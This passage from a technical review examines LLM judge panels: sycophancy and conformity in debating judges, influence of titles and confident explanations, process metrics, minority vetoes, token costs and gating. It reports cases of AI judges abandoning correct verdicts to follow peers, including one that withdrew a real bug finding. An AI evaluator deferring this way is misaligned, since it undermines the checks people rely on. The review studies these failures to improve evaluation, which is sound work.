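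In a debate panel, a judge might accept a faulty program because three other judges have accepted it. It might also accept the program because the prompt mentions a senior engineer's approval, or because the program comes with a confident note explaining why it works. Judges in an independent ensemble cannot see each other's verdicts, but they all read the same prompt and note, so they are likely to err together.

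Even slight pressure from a prompt can sway a judge. In *Context Over Content* (2026), judges read the same 1,520 responses under prompts that differed in one sentence about the consequences of the verdict. That sentence made the judges more lenient, even when it presented deployment as a reward, and they did not acknowledge it in their written reasoning.

Being able to check the facts does not always protect a judge from sycophancy. In a case from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), judges inspected a database and confirmed that all 200 rows a program was supposed to move had arrived. A judge whose prompt included a false expert assessment still failed the program, scoring it 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the assessment.

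Earlier verdicts can also reach a supposedly independent judge by accident. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) lists several routes: a tag on a revised text, a label from a previous stage of the pipeline, and the judge's own score from a previous round.

### Telling sycophancy from persuasion

Suppose judge A accepts a program meant to find the largest number in a list. Judge B objects that the program starts with the largest value set to 0, so it fails when every number is negative, and A changes its verdict to "incorrect". If B is right, A has a good reason to switch, but the transcript would look the same if A had switched only because B objected. We can't tell from A's explanation why it switched, because A can repeat B's argument without checking it.

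An experimenter can test whether the content of B's objection changed A's verdict by returning A to its first verdict and varying B's message. In one version, B returns only "incorrect", with no reason. In another, B claims just as confidently that the program skips the last number, which is false. In a third, A gets no message and judges the program again. If A switches only after B's original, true objection, the content of that objection changed the verdict. If A switches just as often in the other versions, the content made no difference. The false objection is the more revealing test because A can check it against the program, whereas following a bare verdict can be reasonable when the peer is usually right.

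In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) ran several such tests on a panel of seven judges from seven companies. The judges decided whether programs were correct, first blind and then after reading their peers' verdicts and short excerpts of their reasons. Shu hid the peers' names and shuffled their order. The table shows how often the panel was unanimous on the same 280 programs.

| What the judges saw before the verdict | Unanimous (%) |
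|---|---|
| The program only (blind first verdict) | 43.2 |
| A request to look again, with no peers | 83.6 |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2 |
| Peers' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6 |
| Peers' real verdicts with reasons | 93.9 |

Most of the agreement that debate seemed to produce also appeared when judges reconsidered without seeing their peers' verdicts. Showing them their peers' real verdicts added 6 points, and including the reasons added another 4.3, though some of that last gain could come from the longer prompt. Studies that count every move towards the majority as conformity will therefore overstate it unless they also have judges reconsider without seeing their peers' verdicts.

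The result for random verdicts is weaker evidence of conformity than it appears. Shu reports that 89.5 per cent of the judges' changes went towards the random majority. But each random verdict had an 82 per cent chance of being "correct", so the six verdicts shown to a judge had an "incorrect" majority only about 1 per cent of the time. A judge that tended to switch to "correct" for reasons other than conformity would seem to be following the majority. Random verdicts split evenly between "correct" and "incorrect" would test conformity better.

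Judges still clearly deferred in some cases. One judge that had found a real bug withdrew its finding, explaining that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". Overall, debate had little effect on accuracy. On the 291 programs that Shu could follow for three rounds, accuracy rose from 91.8 to 92.4 per cent, a difference of two programs. These programs were easier than average because Shu dropped any program for which a judge failed to return a readable verdict. This removed more than half of the original 600, including most of the closely contested ones.

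### Peacemakers and troublemakers

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, varied sycophancy directly. They define it as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the model's assigned task. A sycophantic debater gives up a right answer to match a wrong one, and a sycophantic judge endorses a polished or confident response despite its errors.

Their debates used Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B to answer questions from MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA over five rounds. The debaters' last answers went either to a vote or to a separate judge, which had to pick one of them, much as a selecting meta-judge does. The team used three measures:

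- The disagreement collapse rate covers questions on which the models first disagreed and at least one was right. It is the share of these that did not end with everyone right.
- The negative agreement rate is how often a model abandons a right answer during a disagreement.
- The sycophancy score, from 0 to 100, is GPT-5-mini's rating of how far a model echoes others instead of reasoning for itself.

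The collapse rate counts a question as a collapse even when three models end two to one in favour of the right answer, which makes the vote correct. With two copies of Llama on CommonsenseQA, the rate was 86.4 per cent.

Across the CommonsenseQA debates, debaters' sycophancy scores correlated at 0.902 with how often they abandoned right answers. The two measures overlap, however, because GPT-5-mini was instructed to look for changed answers when scoring sycophancy. The separate judge's sycophancy score correlated at 0.639 with the collapse rate.

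The next table gives accuracy without any instruction about agreeableness.

| Group | MMLU-Pro: best single (%) | Vote after debate (%) | Judge after debate (%) | CommonsenseQA: best single (%) | Vote after debate (%) | Judge after debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Qwen | 66.5 | 66.6 | 71.1 | 85.5 | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| 2 Llama | 62.9 | 62.0 | 65.6 | 85.0 | 83.7 | 85.3 |
| 1 Qwen, 1 Llama | 66.5 | 65.8 | 72.3 | 85.5 | 81.0 | 86.5 |
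| 3 Qwen | 66.5 | 72.1 | 72.8 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 86.1 |
| 3 Llama | 62.9 | 65.2 | 66.3 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 85.4 |
| 2 Qwen, 1 Llama | 66.5 | 73.0 | 74.2 | 85.5 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| 1 Qwen, 2 Llama | 66.5 | 70.4 | 72.3 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 86.4 |

Groups of three did much better than groups of two on MMLU-Pro, but the table doesn't show how a simple vote on the models' first answers would have scored, so voting alone might explain the gain.

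The team wrote eight system prompts to control sycophancy. Level 8, the "peacemaker", tells the model that its main goal is to please the others, even if that makes it less accurate. Level 1, the "troublemaker", tells it to put accuracy and honesty first, even if that means disagreeing. The name "troublemaker" is misleading because the prompt doesn't tell the model to cause trouble.

On CommonsenseQA, two copies of Qwen scored 83.62 per cent with no instruction. With instructions, they ranged from 81.98 per cent as two peacemakers to 83.87 per cent with the best mix. A Qwen and Llama pair scored 81.00 per cent with no instruction and between 78.95 and 82.06 per cent with instructions, doing best when both were troublemakers. For one Llama and two Qwens, the best mix combined a peacemaker with troublemakers. The mix mattered more on MMLU-Pro, where the best and worst mixes for one Llama and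 one Qwen differed by up to 5.9 points. Changing the separate judge's level made little difference.

Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers and troublemakers. Their results support avoiding a group made up only of peacemakers more strongly than they support any particular mix. The test uses about 1,200 CommonsenseQA questions, so each score has a standard error of about one percentage point. For two Qwen models, the best of 45 combinations got only three more questions right than giving no instruction did.

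### Titles and authority

Panel designers often give judges different roles for variety, and some of those roles carry authority. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, tested nine of them in ChatEval. They took three from each of three categories in social psychology:

- Legitimate power comes from a formal position (judge, foreman, management).
- Referent power comes from respect or personal appeal (supervisor, leader, mentor).
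- Expert power comes from knowledge (specialist, expert, attorney).

A referee called "General Public" spoke first and then alternated with the referee in the authoritative role for 12 turns. They compared pairs of texts, 80 from FairEval and 60 from Topical-Chat. The team recorded the authority's preference at turn 2 and checked how often General Public agreed with it at turns 1, 4, 8 and 12. Most of the change in agreement had happened by turn 4. The table shows the rise in agreement from turn 1 to turn 4, in percentage points, averaged by category from the published results. The last row comes from a second experiment in which both referees were General Public.

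| Second referee | GPT-4o, FairEval | GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | DeepSeek R1, FairEval | DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate power | 1.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Referent power | 8.4 | 18.3 | 11.7 | 9.4 |
| Expert power | 7.9 | 14.4 | 10.4 | 8.3 |
| General Public | 7.5 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Choi, Kwon and colleagues conclude that expert and referent roles have more influence than legitimate ones in both GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The averages support this only for GPT-4o. Referees without any title also converged, so only part of each rise can come from authority.

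The second experiment is more informative. The team took conversations between two General Public referees and changed only the second referee's label. With GPT-4o on FairEval, the referees agreed 91.3 per cent of the time at the first measurement when both had the General Public label, and 65.0 per cent when the second was called "Expert". The new label seems to have made the second referee less likely to follow the first. Some of the drop may come from ties, which GPT-4o often chose when given an authority label. DeepSeek R1 rarely chose ties, and its agreement fell only from 93.8 to 85.0 per cent.

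A title gave a referee influence only when the referee preferred one text. With GPT-4o, the General Public referee's agreement with the authority rose by about 29 to 36 points by turn 4 when the authority preferred one text, but fell by about as much when the authority called a tie.

The team chose comparisons with no definitive right answer, so that referees would not converge just because one of them was right. The study therefore measures influence but not whether it made the verdicts worse. A developer who wants varied judges can avoid the problem by giving them different things to check and no titles.

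### Measuring how a panel reached agreement

When there is no answer key, a developer might look for signs of sycophancy in the discussion itself. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) propose four measures for this in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*. In each round, every participant states a position from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and another model rates the quality of the participant's reasons from 0 to 1.

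- Engagement is the average size of a change in position, multiplied by the quality of the reasons. A move from −1 to 1 with reasons rated 0.8 counts as 1.6.
- Responsiveness measures how often participants move closer to the average position that the others held in the previous round, and it gives well-argued moves more weight.
- Influence asymmetry credits a participant whenever someone else moves towards its previous position. It is 0 if everyone has equal credit and 1 if one participant has it all. If three participants have 75, 12.5 and 12.5 per cent of the credit, it is 0.33.
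- Balance is low if positions converge suddenly or if disagreement keeps rising and falling.

The formulas for the last two are

asymmetry = 1 − H(p) / log A

balance = (1 − C_max / C_total) × (1 − V / (T − 2))

H(p) is the entropy of the shares of credit, and A is the number of participants. C_total is the total fall in the spread of positions, C_max is the largest fall in one round, V is the number of times the spread reverses direction, and T is the number of rounds.

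Pitre and colleagues tested the measures by telling GPT-4o participants to misbehave in political debates. When participants agreed without evidence, engagement fell by 64 per cent and the other measures worsened by 31 to 42 per cent. Engagement fell by 81 per cent when participants refused to change their positions, so a low engagement score can mean either sycophancy or stubbornness. Balance has a similar problem, because a panel that rightly changes its mind after one decisive argument scores about 0.

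The team also asked people to choose the better of two debates on city planning or politics. Choosing by the average of the four measures matched people's choice 70 to 75 per cent of the time, while choosing the debate with more consensus matched it only 51 to 57 per cent. Some of the agreement with the four measures came from the instructions, which told annotators to consider engagement, responsiveness and fair influence.

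In debates on 100 MMLU-Pro questions, groups that began with a wrong majority reached the right answer 74 per cent of the time when their process scores were high and 40 per cent when they were low. This comparison is partly circular, because such a group cannot normally recover unless someone changes an answer, and changing answers raises the engagement score. The scores are more useful for finding suspicious transcripts to read than for certifying a verdict.

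### Remedies for debate panels

Blind first verdicts limit the first speaker's influence and leave a record of disagreement. In Shu's study, the panel was wrong on 24 programs before discussion and split on 16 of them, so a developer could have sent the split cases to a person. After three rounds, it was wrong on 22 and unanimous on all of them. Shu also tried replacing one judge's vote with the result of running some of the program's tests. This corrected two blind majority verdicts, but none after discussion, when hardly any votes were close. Judges still converged after the blind round, so its benefit depends on keeping the blind verdicts and acting on them.

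Hiding identities addresses a different problem, which is that a judge may weight a verdict by whose it is. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) extends the vote-counting model from *Debate or Vote* by letting a participant weight its own answer and a peer's differently. Suppose a judge's belief is 6 for its own verdict and 4 for its peer's. If it adds 1 to each, the totals are 7 and 5, and it keeps its verdict with probability 7/12, or 58 per cent. If it adds 1 to its own and 3 to its peer's, both total 7, and it switches half the time despite having started with more confidence in its own.

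The team then measured how often, in a disagreement, models adopted a peer's answer and how often they kept their own. With identical copies of one model, neither answer is better on average, so the two rates should be equal. For Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, the gap was 0.608 in favour of the peer. Removing the labels that marked answers as "yours" or "another's" reduced the gap to 0.024. Most of the other models also favoured their peers' answers, though Mistral-7B favoured its own on school mathematics.

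These tasks involved answering questions. Being equally likely to follow either side also does not make the result more accurate. Even with names removed, judges can still see how many others are on each side. Shu's judges read responses from anonymous peers, and 96.3 per cent of the changes they made still went towards the majority.

The evidence for assigning judges to dissent is weaker. Instructing models to disagree when accuracy requires it gained about 1 point for Yao and colleagues' mixed pair and not much more in Xu and colleagues' test. Requiring a judge to oppose its peers is riskier, because some of them are right. In Ma and colleagues' work, critics prompted towards disagreement made judges less consistent.

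Wynn and colleagues promised models points for correct answers in the prompt, which did not help. Yao and colleagues used a similar prompt that told models to put accuracy first, and it had small effects. Neither study trained models to keep right answers under pressure, which would be a stronger intervention than prompting.

Choosing judges that are less swayed by their peers may matter more than changing the prompt. Among Shu's judges, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7 per cent of its verdicts after reading its peers and Kimi-K2.6 changed 2.3 per cent, while GPT-4o-mini changed 24.1 per cent and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1 per cent. The order was almost the same when the peers' verdicts were random. However, if the judges never change their verdicts, discussion gives the panel no advantage over a vote.

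### Deference to the output

None of these remedies helps when the output itself sways the judges. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images. Each judge worked alone and saw the same answers with and without an explanation.

On average, the judges rejected 42.4 per cent of wrong answers when they saw only the answer and 29.7 per cent when it came with an ordinary justification. Their rejections of right answers also fell, from 23.3 to 12.6 per cent. The justifications made judges more willing to accept answers without clearly improving their ability to tell right from wrong. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points because the two effects nearly cancelled out, so a developer could easily miss the problem.

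The judges responded to the content of the explanations. Text that would fit any answer made them slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. Deliberately persuasive arguments worked no better than plain ones.

Twelve of the 14 judges became more willing to accept answers when they saw explanations, so a majority vote among them would offer little protection. GPT-5.4's rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 35.4 to 27.1 per cent. The two exceptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers. Telling judges to decide conservatively helped on average, but the effect ranged from a gain of 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B to a loss of 1 point for InternVL3.5-8B.

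### Agreeable judges and the minority veto

Judges can be too accepting even without a persuasive explanation. In *Beyond Consensus: Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5 per cent of it invalid.

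Most judges accepted more than 96 per cent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5 per cent, but accepted only 83.8 per cent of the valid feedback. The team calls this pattern agreeableness bias. It does not prove deference, since a judge may fail to notice a mistake. The prompt may also have encouraged acceptance, because it said the feedback came from a teaching assistant and the worked example showed feedback that the judge should accept.

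The study mainly aimed to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, and its "error" is the gap between that estimate and the share humans judged valid. The worst single judge's largest error across the six labelled models was 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote of all 14 judges reduced the largest error only to 14.8 points, while a minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least four judges call it invalid, reduced it to 2.8.

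Those two results come from different versions of the data. About 9.7 per cent of the judges' verdicts were missing or unreadable, and the majority vote effectively counted them against the feedback. After the team repaired most of them, the majority vote's largest error was 4.8 points, which can be fairly compared with the veto's 2.8. The veto's advantage on incomplete data is still useful, because judges often return badly formatted verdicts. Choosing four as the threshold required human labels.

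The veto also rejects good feedback. It accepted 95.5 per cent of valid pieces and rejected 30.9 per cent of invalid ones, while the majority vote rejected 19.2 per cent of invalid ones. If 75 of 1,000 pieces of feedback were invalid, the veto would correctly reject about 23 and wrongly reject about 42, so nearly two thirds of its rejections would be mistakes. It would also accept the other 52 invalid pieces.

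The estimate is accurate because the 42 wrong rejections largely offset the 52 wrong acceptances. Using the veto, the estimated share of valid feedback would be 93.5 per cent, when the true figure was 92.5. If 20 per cent of the feedback were invalid and the judges had the same error rates, the estimate would be about 90 per cent instead of 80. The veto is much less useful for blocking individual bad outputs than the 2.8-point error suggests. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also reject more valid feedback. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback was missed by all 14 judges, so no voting threshold could catch it.

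Jain and colleagues got better estimates by correcting for each judge's leniency. If g is the true share of valid feedback, a is the share of valid feedback that a judge accepts and b is the share of invalid feedback that it catches, then the judge will accept

P = g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − b)

Suppose human labels show that a judge accepts 97 per cent of valid feedback and catches 25 per cent of invalid feedback, accepting the other 75 per cent. If it accepts 92 per cent of a new model's feedback, the estimated share of that feedback that is valid is (0.92 − 0.75) / (0.97 − 0.75), or about 77 per cent. The correction is large and sensitive to small changes in the acceptance rate. If the judge had accepted 93 per cent, the estimate would be about 82 per cent.

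The team fitted this equation to all 14 judges and all 14 models at once, with a penalty for departing from the human labels. Without labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for one model's feedback, the method matched the best veto. With labels for five, its error averaged 1.2 points over tests that each left out one model, which is not strictly comparable with the veto's largest error across six models. The method also assumes that a judge is equally lenient towards every model, and it estimates only the overall share of valid feedback, without identifying which pieces are wrong.

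## Compute cost, long contexts and debating only when judges disagree

Language model providers charge for each token, a word or piece of a word, that a model reads or writes. A discussion costs more than a vote because it calls each judge several times instead of once, and the later calls are longer since they include the other judges' reasons. Any gain in accuracy has to be worth the extra cost, since a developer could spend the same money on a stronger judge or on human graders.

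### Counting the tokens

Suppose that each of N judges reads a prompt of P tokens, containing the instructions and the output to be judged, and writes a verdict with reasons that takes V tokens. An independent ensemble uses

N × (P + V)

A debate panel uses the same amount in its blind first round. In every later round, each judge rereads the prompt, reads messages from K peers and writes a new verdict, which adds

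N × (P + K × V + V)

If each judge reads every other judge's message, K is N − 1, so five judges read a total of 20 messages per round and ten judges read 90. Some panels also keep the whole history in the prompt, so a judge in round r reads K × (r − 1) messages. The total number of messages read then grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds.

Suppose five judges compare two replies. The instructions, question and replies take 1,500 tokens, and each verdict with reasons takes 300. An independent vote uses 5 × (1,500 + 300) = 9,000 tokens. A three-round debate starts with the same blind vote, then adds two rounds in which each judge also reads the other four judges' latest verdicts. Each of these rounds uses 5 × (1,500 + 4 × 300 + 300) = 15,000 tokens, so the whole debate uses 39,000. If the judges see the whole history, each reads eight earlier verdicts in the third round, which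 then uses 5 × (1,500 + 8 × 300 + 300) = 21,000 tokens and raises the total to 45,000.

| Procedure | Tokens read | Tokens written | Total | 1,000 items, small model | 1,000 items, stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1,500 | 300 | 1,800 | $0.40 | $9 |
| Vote of five | 7,500 | 1,500 | 9,000 | $1.98 | $45 |
| Debate, latest messages only | 34,500 | 4,500 | 39,000 | $8.58 | $171 |
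| Debate, whole history | 40,500 | 4,500 | 45,000 | $9.90 | $189 |

The small-model column uses $0.22 per million tokens, Amazon's 2026 price for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column assumes illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, the debate costs 3.8 times as much as the vote while using 4.3 times as many tokens, because most of the extra tokens are cheaper input tokens. The gap widens quickly in long debates. After ten rounds, this panel would have used 144,000 tokens per item if prompts included only the latest messages and 360,000 if they included the whole history.

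Prompt caching reduces the cost of rereading. The provider stores the opening part of a prompt and charges less when a later call begins with exactly the same text. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price and the five judges are different models, caching the item lowers the cost of the debate from $171 to about $131 and leaves the vote at $45. If the judges are five copies of one model, they can share the stored prompt, which lowers the vote to about $29 and the debate to $114. Shuffling the peer messages separately for each judge protects against order effects but stops the copies from sharing that part of the prompt.

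Caching does little to reduce waiting time. Independent judges can all work at once, so a vote takes only as long as its slowest judge, while a debate has to wait for the slowest judge in every round. If each verdict takes six seconds, the vote takes six seconds and the three-round debate takes at least 18 seconds. If the judges speak in turn, as in ChatEval, the 15 verdicts take 90 seconds.

### Ten-member teams and the cost of reading peers

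Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, compared debate with a cheaper way of taking a second look. This is an answering study, in which teams of ten copies of a small model solved problems over three rounds and then voted. GSM-Hard consists of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard of exam questions in subjects such as college physics and accounting. After the first round, the teams worked in one of three ways:

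- In peer debate, each copy read the other nine copies' answers, their stated confidence and up to 140 tokens of their reasoning.
- In self-correction, each copy reread only its own previous answer.
- In the third arm, each copy read reasoning about unrelated problems.

The self-correcting team is an independent ensemble whose members revise their work, so the comparison isolates what reading peers added.

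| Task and model | One copy (%) | Debate (%) | Unrelated reasoning (%) | Self-correction (%) | Tokens, debate | Tokens, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
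| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Self-correction beat debate in all six rows. The difference between debate and the best other method was statistically significant for Qwen and Ministral on both tasks, but not for Llama. The Qwen row for GSM-Hard covers 1,017 problems, and the other rows each cover 100 problems, run three times.

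According to the abstract, debate uses 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction, but the totals in the table give 2.2 to 3.4. The abstract correctly gives the maximum per problem as 28,631, while the introduction's figure of 23,816 is the maximum for GSM-Hard alone.

Even these totals seem to cover only the final round. Qwen's debate prompts on GSM-Hard were 12,752 tokens longer than its self-correction prompts. One round of debate would account for about that much, since ten copies each read nine messages of 140 tokens, or 12,600 tokens in all. Over all three rounds, debate would have used roughly 39,000 tokens per problem and self-correction 13,000.

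Bertalanič and Fortuna blame three kinds of failure, but their own controls weaken the case for each. Their best-known figure is that copies adopted the majority answer up to 85.5 per cent of the time, with the highest rate for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. The appendices define this measure as the share of copies whose final answer matches the most common peer answer, including those that started with it. Before any discussion, 87.2 per cent of Qwen's copies on MMLU-Hard already agreed with their team's most common answer. GSM-Hard gives better evidence of conformity, since agreement rose from 58.4 to 83.5 per cent under debate but only to 73.0 per cent under self-correction.

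Copies also abandoned right answers after reading their peers. The share they abandoned, called the subversion rate, ranged from 6.9 per cent for Qwen to 70.0 per cent for Ministral, both on GSM-Hard. Qwen's copies abandoned 6.2 per cent of their right answers when they reread only their own work, so reading their peers added little to Qwen's rate.

The vote then discarded right answers that at least one copy still had. For Ministral on GSM-Hard, at least one copy had the right answer on 53.0 per cent of problems, but the team chose it on only 20.7 per cent, a gap of 32.3 points. But on MMLU-Hard, the gap was larger under self-correction than under debate for all three models (41.7 points against 24.3 for Llama). Under self-correction, the ten copies stay independent and give more varied answers to a four-option question, so at least one is more likely to be right by luck.

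Qwen's ten copies benefited from a second look at the GSM-Hard problems. Before discussion, at least one copy was right on only 39.7 per cent of them, so no vote at that stage could have matched the 58.8 per cent that debate reached. The first prompt limited reasoning to four lines, which may explain much of the improvement. A single Qwen copy allowed to reason at length scored 66.7 per cent on MMLU-Hard with 619 tokens, compared with 60.7 per cent for debate. On GSM-Hard, the single copy scored 43.5 per cent, still below debate.

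Small follow-up tests of debate with other models, using 100 problems per task, gave mixed results. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-32B scored 58.6 per cent on GSM-Hard after debate and 63.0 after self-correction. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 90.0 per cent after debate, 87.0 after self-correction and 86.0 on its first vote. Debate used 21,472 tokens per question, while a single copy used 1,473 and scored 85.0 per cent.

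### When the context becomes too long

Long transcripts can cause two kinds of context saturation. The first is overflow, where the text no longer fits in the context window. The call may then fail, or the software may drop the oldest part of the transcript, which could be the instructions or the output under review. The second is a loss of accuracy while everything still fits.

Current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, so most judge panels stay well below the limit. In the five-judge example, the longest prompt has 3,900 tokens even with the whole history. But if ten judges each wrote a 1,000-token verdict in each of ten rounds, each judge would read 81,000 tokens of peer messages in the last round. Panels that judge long reports or the logs of software agents also start with a long prompt, and every judge has to reread it in each round.

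Models can hit the output limit much sooner. Bertalanič and Fortuna at first allowed 350 tokens per answer on MMLU-Hard. After reading its peers' answers, Ministral wrote increasingly long reasoning and often ran out of tokens before stating its own. By the third round, 82.2 per cent of its answers in debate were unreadable, compared with 30.3 per cent in self-correction, so a team of ten had fewer than two valid votes on average. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, every answer was readable, and debate trailed self-correction by 3.3 points instead of 26.3. A developer who did not count unreadable answers would have blamed bad reasoning for a formatting problem.

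The 2025 paper *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. As the input grew, performance fell by 13.9 to 85 per cent, even though the models could find all the relevant information and the input was well within their advertised context limits. Performance also fell when the relevant evidence came immediately before the question. Asking the model to recite the evidence before solving the problem helped. A judge could likewise quote the relevant passages before giving its verdict, though the paper did not test judges or debates.

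This effect probably explains little of what happened to the ten-member teams, because a Qwen copy in the debate read only about 1,600 tokens per call. Ministral's accuracy on GSM-Hard still fell from 48.3 to 31.3 per cent when it read about 1,000 tokens of unrelated reasoning instead of rereading its own work undisturbed. Qwen's rose slightly under the same treatment. Some models are easily distracted, so a debate can harm them even when its transcript is short.

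Debates also vary greatly in length. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, tested several procedures with one 7-billion-parameter model on school science questions. Debate among peers scored 90.3 per cent, while a single critique followed by a revision scored 91.8 and used much less compute on average. Some debates reached about 70,000 tokens, and question length was a poor predictor of which ones would. Wrong answers were concentrated among the longer runs. Hard questions lead to both long arguments and wrong answers, so this does not show that length caused the errors. A developer should still set a token limit for each item, because the average is a poor guide to how long the longest debates will be.

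### Shortening what the judges read

A panel can use fewer tokens if each member reads fewer of the others' messages. When Bertalanič and Fortuna had each Qwen copy read two random peers instead of nine, token use fell by 55 per cent on both GSM-Hard and MMLU-Hard. Accuracy barely changed, going from 58.8 to 59.7 per cent on GSM-Hard and staying at 60.7 per cent on MMLU-Hard, but neither version beat self-correction.

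*S²-MAD* (2025) filters messages by content so that each participant receives only those that differ from its own view and do not repeat one another. Bertalanič and Fortuna cite a reduction in token use of up to 94.5 per cent for this method. In a judge panel, such a filter would hide how many peers hold each view, which might make judges less likely to follow the majority. However, a judge whose verdict is correct would see only messages that disagree with it.

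Truncation keeps every message but shortens it. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) limits how much participants write in the first two rounds, lets them answer in full in the last, and combines these limits with a method that prunes the debate. At one setting, the pruned debate reached 63.0 per cent accuracy at a relative cost of 84.5 per cent, while full debate under the same limits reached 60.7 per cent accuracy at a relative cost above 89 per cent. When judges debate, truncation could remove a decisive objection and leave only the introduction to it. Asking judges to state their verdict and strongest evidence first would reduce that risk.

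A summary can replace the messages altogether. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), where models evaluate the reasoning of other models, a moderator keeps a running summary of what the jurors agree on and checks whether to stop. The moderator sees the discussion but not the problem or the reasoning under review, because it would otherwise form its own opinion and could suppress dissent by never giving the dissenter a turn. But it therefore cannot check the claims it summarises, and it may turn a specific objection into a vague one.

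Summaries save fewer tokens than they seem to, because the moderator uses tokens to produce them. In the five-judge example, giving each judge one 300-token summary instead of the other four judges' messages saves 4,500 tokens of reading per round. But the moderator has to read all five messages and write the summary, which takes 1,800 tokens, plus those in its instructions.

### Debating only the split items

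Skipping debate on most items saves more compute. The judges vote first and debate only the items on which they disagree, a procedure known as gating.

Suppose the five judges disagree on 200 of 1,000 items. Voting on every item uses 9 million tokens, and two rounds of discussion on those 200 use another 6 million. The total of 15 million is 62 per cent less than the 39 million needed to debate every item. At the stronger model's prices, this costs $70 instead of $171.

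Suppose the vote is right on 736 of the 800 unanimous items and 120 of the 200 split ones, or 856 in all. If discussion corrects 30 of the 80 wrong majorities and overturns 12 of the 120 right ones, the total rises to 874. The discussion costs about $25, or about $1.40 for each of the 18 extra right verdicts. The developer could instead spend $9 to send the 200 split items to a single judge that costs five times as much per token. That judge would have to be right on 138 of them to match the debate.

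In *JudgePanel* (2026), three evaluators discuss an item only if their independent verdicts differ, and a final judge decides if they still cannot agree. *JudgePanel* then trains a 14-billion-parameter model to write the whole discussion by itself, using about 8,700 transcripts that ended in the right verdict. This moves most of the panel's computation into training.

It is less obvious how much disagreement should trigger a debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) tested this with two small models on 300 questions that require combining several facts. Each model answered each question three times independently. In a separate run, two copies of the model debated and a moderator decided. "Gained" counts questions that the vote among the independent answers got wrong and the debate got right, and "lost" counts the reverse.

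| First three answers | Llama 3.1 8B: vote → debate (%) | Gained / lost | Ministral 3 8B: vote → debate (%) | Gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 52 → 51 | 17 / 18 | 74 → 70 | 5 / 8 |
| Two against one | 43 → 40 | 14 / 17 | 52 → 45 | 8 / 16 |
| All different | 16 → 35 | 16 / 2 | 19 → 25 | 14 / 9 |

Debate helped only when all three answers differed. Llama scored 45.0 per cent overall when it debated only those questions, compared with 43.7 for debating everything and 40.3 for voting on everything. Ministral scored 50.7 per cent with the same approach, compared with 49.0 for voting on everything. Both gains over the better of always debating and always voting are small enough to be due to chance.

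The result is discouraging for correct/incorrect verdicts, because three judges with two options can disagree only by splitting two against one, and debate lowered both models' accuracy in the row for those splits. Discussion also corrected hardly any of the errors made by Shu's panel of code judges, even though most were on split items.

A system can also use a single model's output to decide whether to hold a debate. In *iMAD* (2025), one model answers a question and criticises its own answer, and a trained classifier looks for signs of hesitation that suggest a debate is needed. On a set of medical questions, iMAD used 68 per cent fewer tokens than debating every question and scored higher. DOWN, a simpler method based on the model's confidence, used about as many tokens as iMAD, but on a set of questions about images it hardly improved on a single model.

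### Stopping when the verdicts settle

A panel can save tokens by ending a debate early. The simplest rules detect unproductive rounds. *HCP-MAD* (2026), which pairs two different models on answering tasks, declares a deadlock when both models keep their conflicting answers round after round or keep swapping them. It then ends the debate and escalates the question to a vote. Hu, Tan and colleagues' rule, by contrast, requires knowing which judges are right.

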